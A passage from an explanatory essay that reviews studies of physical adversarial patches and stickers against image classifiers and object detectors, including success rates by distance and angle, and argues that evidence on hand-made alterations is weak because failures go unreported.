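The adversarially trained models were much better at resisting the tiny changes they had trained on, so the training had worked, but Wu and colleagues concluded that it had prepared the models for the wrong attack. They then trained models on pictures in which an algorithm placed a small rectangle anywhere and filled it with a confusing pattern. These models resisted both the spectacles and the stickers well, although neither is a single rectangle.

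The spectacles and stickers in these tests had computed colours and existed only in edited pictures, so plain tape might be easier to defend against. Wu and colleagues also mention malware research in which training on simplified mathematical changes did protect against realistic attacks. Adversarial training may therefore help against hand-made changes in some systems, but its success against tiny perturbations is no evidence that it will.

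### Physical tests in 2026

Recent physical tests have continued to use computed patches, but one included a control that says something about crude changes. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tried to hide cars from a detector that looks down from above. They computed a patch for the roof and long strips for the ground around the car. For comparison, they used random patches of the same sizes. In edited pictures, the detector's mean average precision, out of 100, was as follows:

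| Position of the patch | No patch | Random | Computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 56.2 | 20.0 | 6.0 |
| Around three sides of the car | 56.2 | 27.3 | 7.5 |
| On the left and right | 56.2 | 39.7 | 10.9 |

The random roof patch produced 72% of the drop that the computed one did, but it was only 40% as effective at lowering the detector's confidence in each car. Much of the effect evidently came from covering the roof with any busy pattern, though computing the pattern added a good deal.

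Woo and Lee then printed computed patches and filmed cars from about 40 metres up in a street and 60 metres up over a car park. In the edited pictures, the strips around the car had reduced the detector's confidence most, by 85.5%. In the street, the roof patches worked better, cutting average confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level, compared with 43% and 75% for the strips. The researchers thought this was because the roof patch was more consistently visible. It was 84 cm across at its narrowest, while the strips were 20 cm wide. The study does not report filming the random patches, which would have shown whether they kept their effect as well as the computed ones did.

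Distance and angle can matter even at close range. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, printed a computed patch for each of seven objects, including a stop sign and a laptop, and took about 305 photographs per object. The patches produced the chosen wrong answer in 45% of the photographs:

| Distance | Under 15° from head-on | 15° to 45° | Over 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
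| 1 to 3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | Not reported |

The high rate at steep angles between 1 and 3 metres does not fit the pattern, perhaps because only some of the objects contributed to it. A single average leaves out much of this variation with distance and angle.

Yuan and Zhang also tested the common research shortcut of tilting and shrinking a picture of the patch by computer and pasting it into a photograph. For steep angles at less than a metre, this predicted a 60% success rate, but the printed patches almost never worked. Testing a hand-made sticker in an image editor could be misleading in the same way.

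In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), people wore printed patches to hide from detectors, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. The patches worked best from straight ahead at 1 to 1.5 metres. A car at 30 mph covers 1.5 metres in about a tenth of a second, so success at that distance is weak evidence that a patch would stop the car from detecting a pedestrian early enough to avoid a collision.

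### Missing failures and missing comparisons

The main reason to doubt hand-made changes is that people rarely publish the ones that fail. Suppose 50 people each try ten alterations, and 2% of the alterations work. The ten successes may appear in papers and videos, while the 490 failures go unreported. A reader would then conclude that simple tricks work well, when almost all of them fail. The failed speckle in the wiper experiment is one of the few failures on record, and Tencent Keen Security Lab mentioned it only while reporting a success.

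It is also hard to control which wrong answer a physical change produces. *APRICOT* (2019) is a collection of photographs of printed patches, each patch computed to make a detector report a particular object. In photographs taken head-on, the patches caused some false detection in 20% to 43% of cases, depending on the test, but the intended one in only 4% to 17%. Eykholt and colleagues had more control with a sticker on a coffee mug. The classifier got the mug wrong in every photograph and gave the chosen answer, "cash machine", in 71% of them.

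Those patches and stickers were generated by algorithms to produce a particular answer. Someone working by hand usually has less control over the answer, unless the model can read and the attacker can write the answer out. An attacker who only wants a car to miss a sign may not care, but one who wants a car to speed up needs the camera to read a higher speed limit.

Nobody appears to have put a hand-designed mark and a computed one of the same size on the same object, photographed both over a range of distances and angles, and counted the errors, which would settle the matter. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) tests many classifiers, but it compares computed patches with random ones, not with patches a person designed. In the toaster tests, a person chose the object, but the tests did not use a camera. The missing experiment would need only a printer, some tape and a model that the researchers can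 test freely. For the comparison to be fair, they would have to choose the hand-made marks before testing them and report every one that failed.
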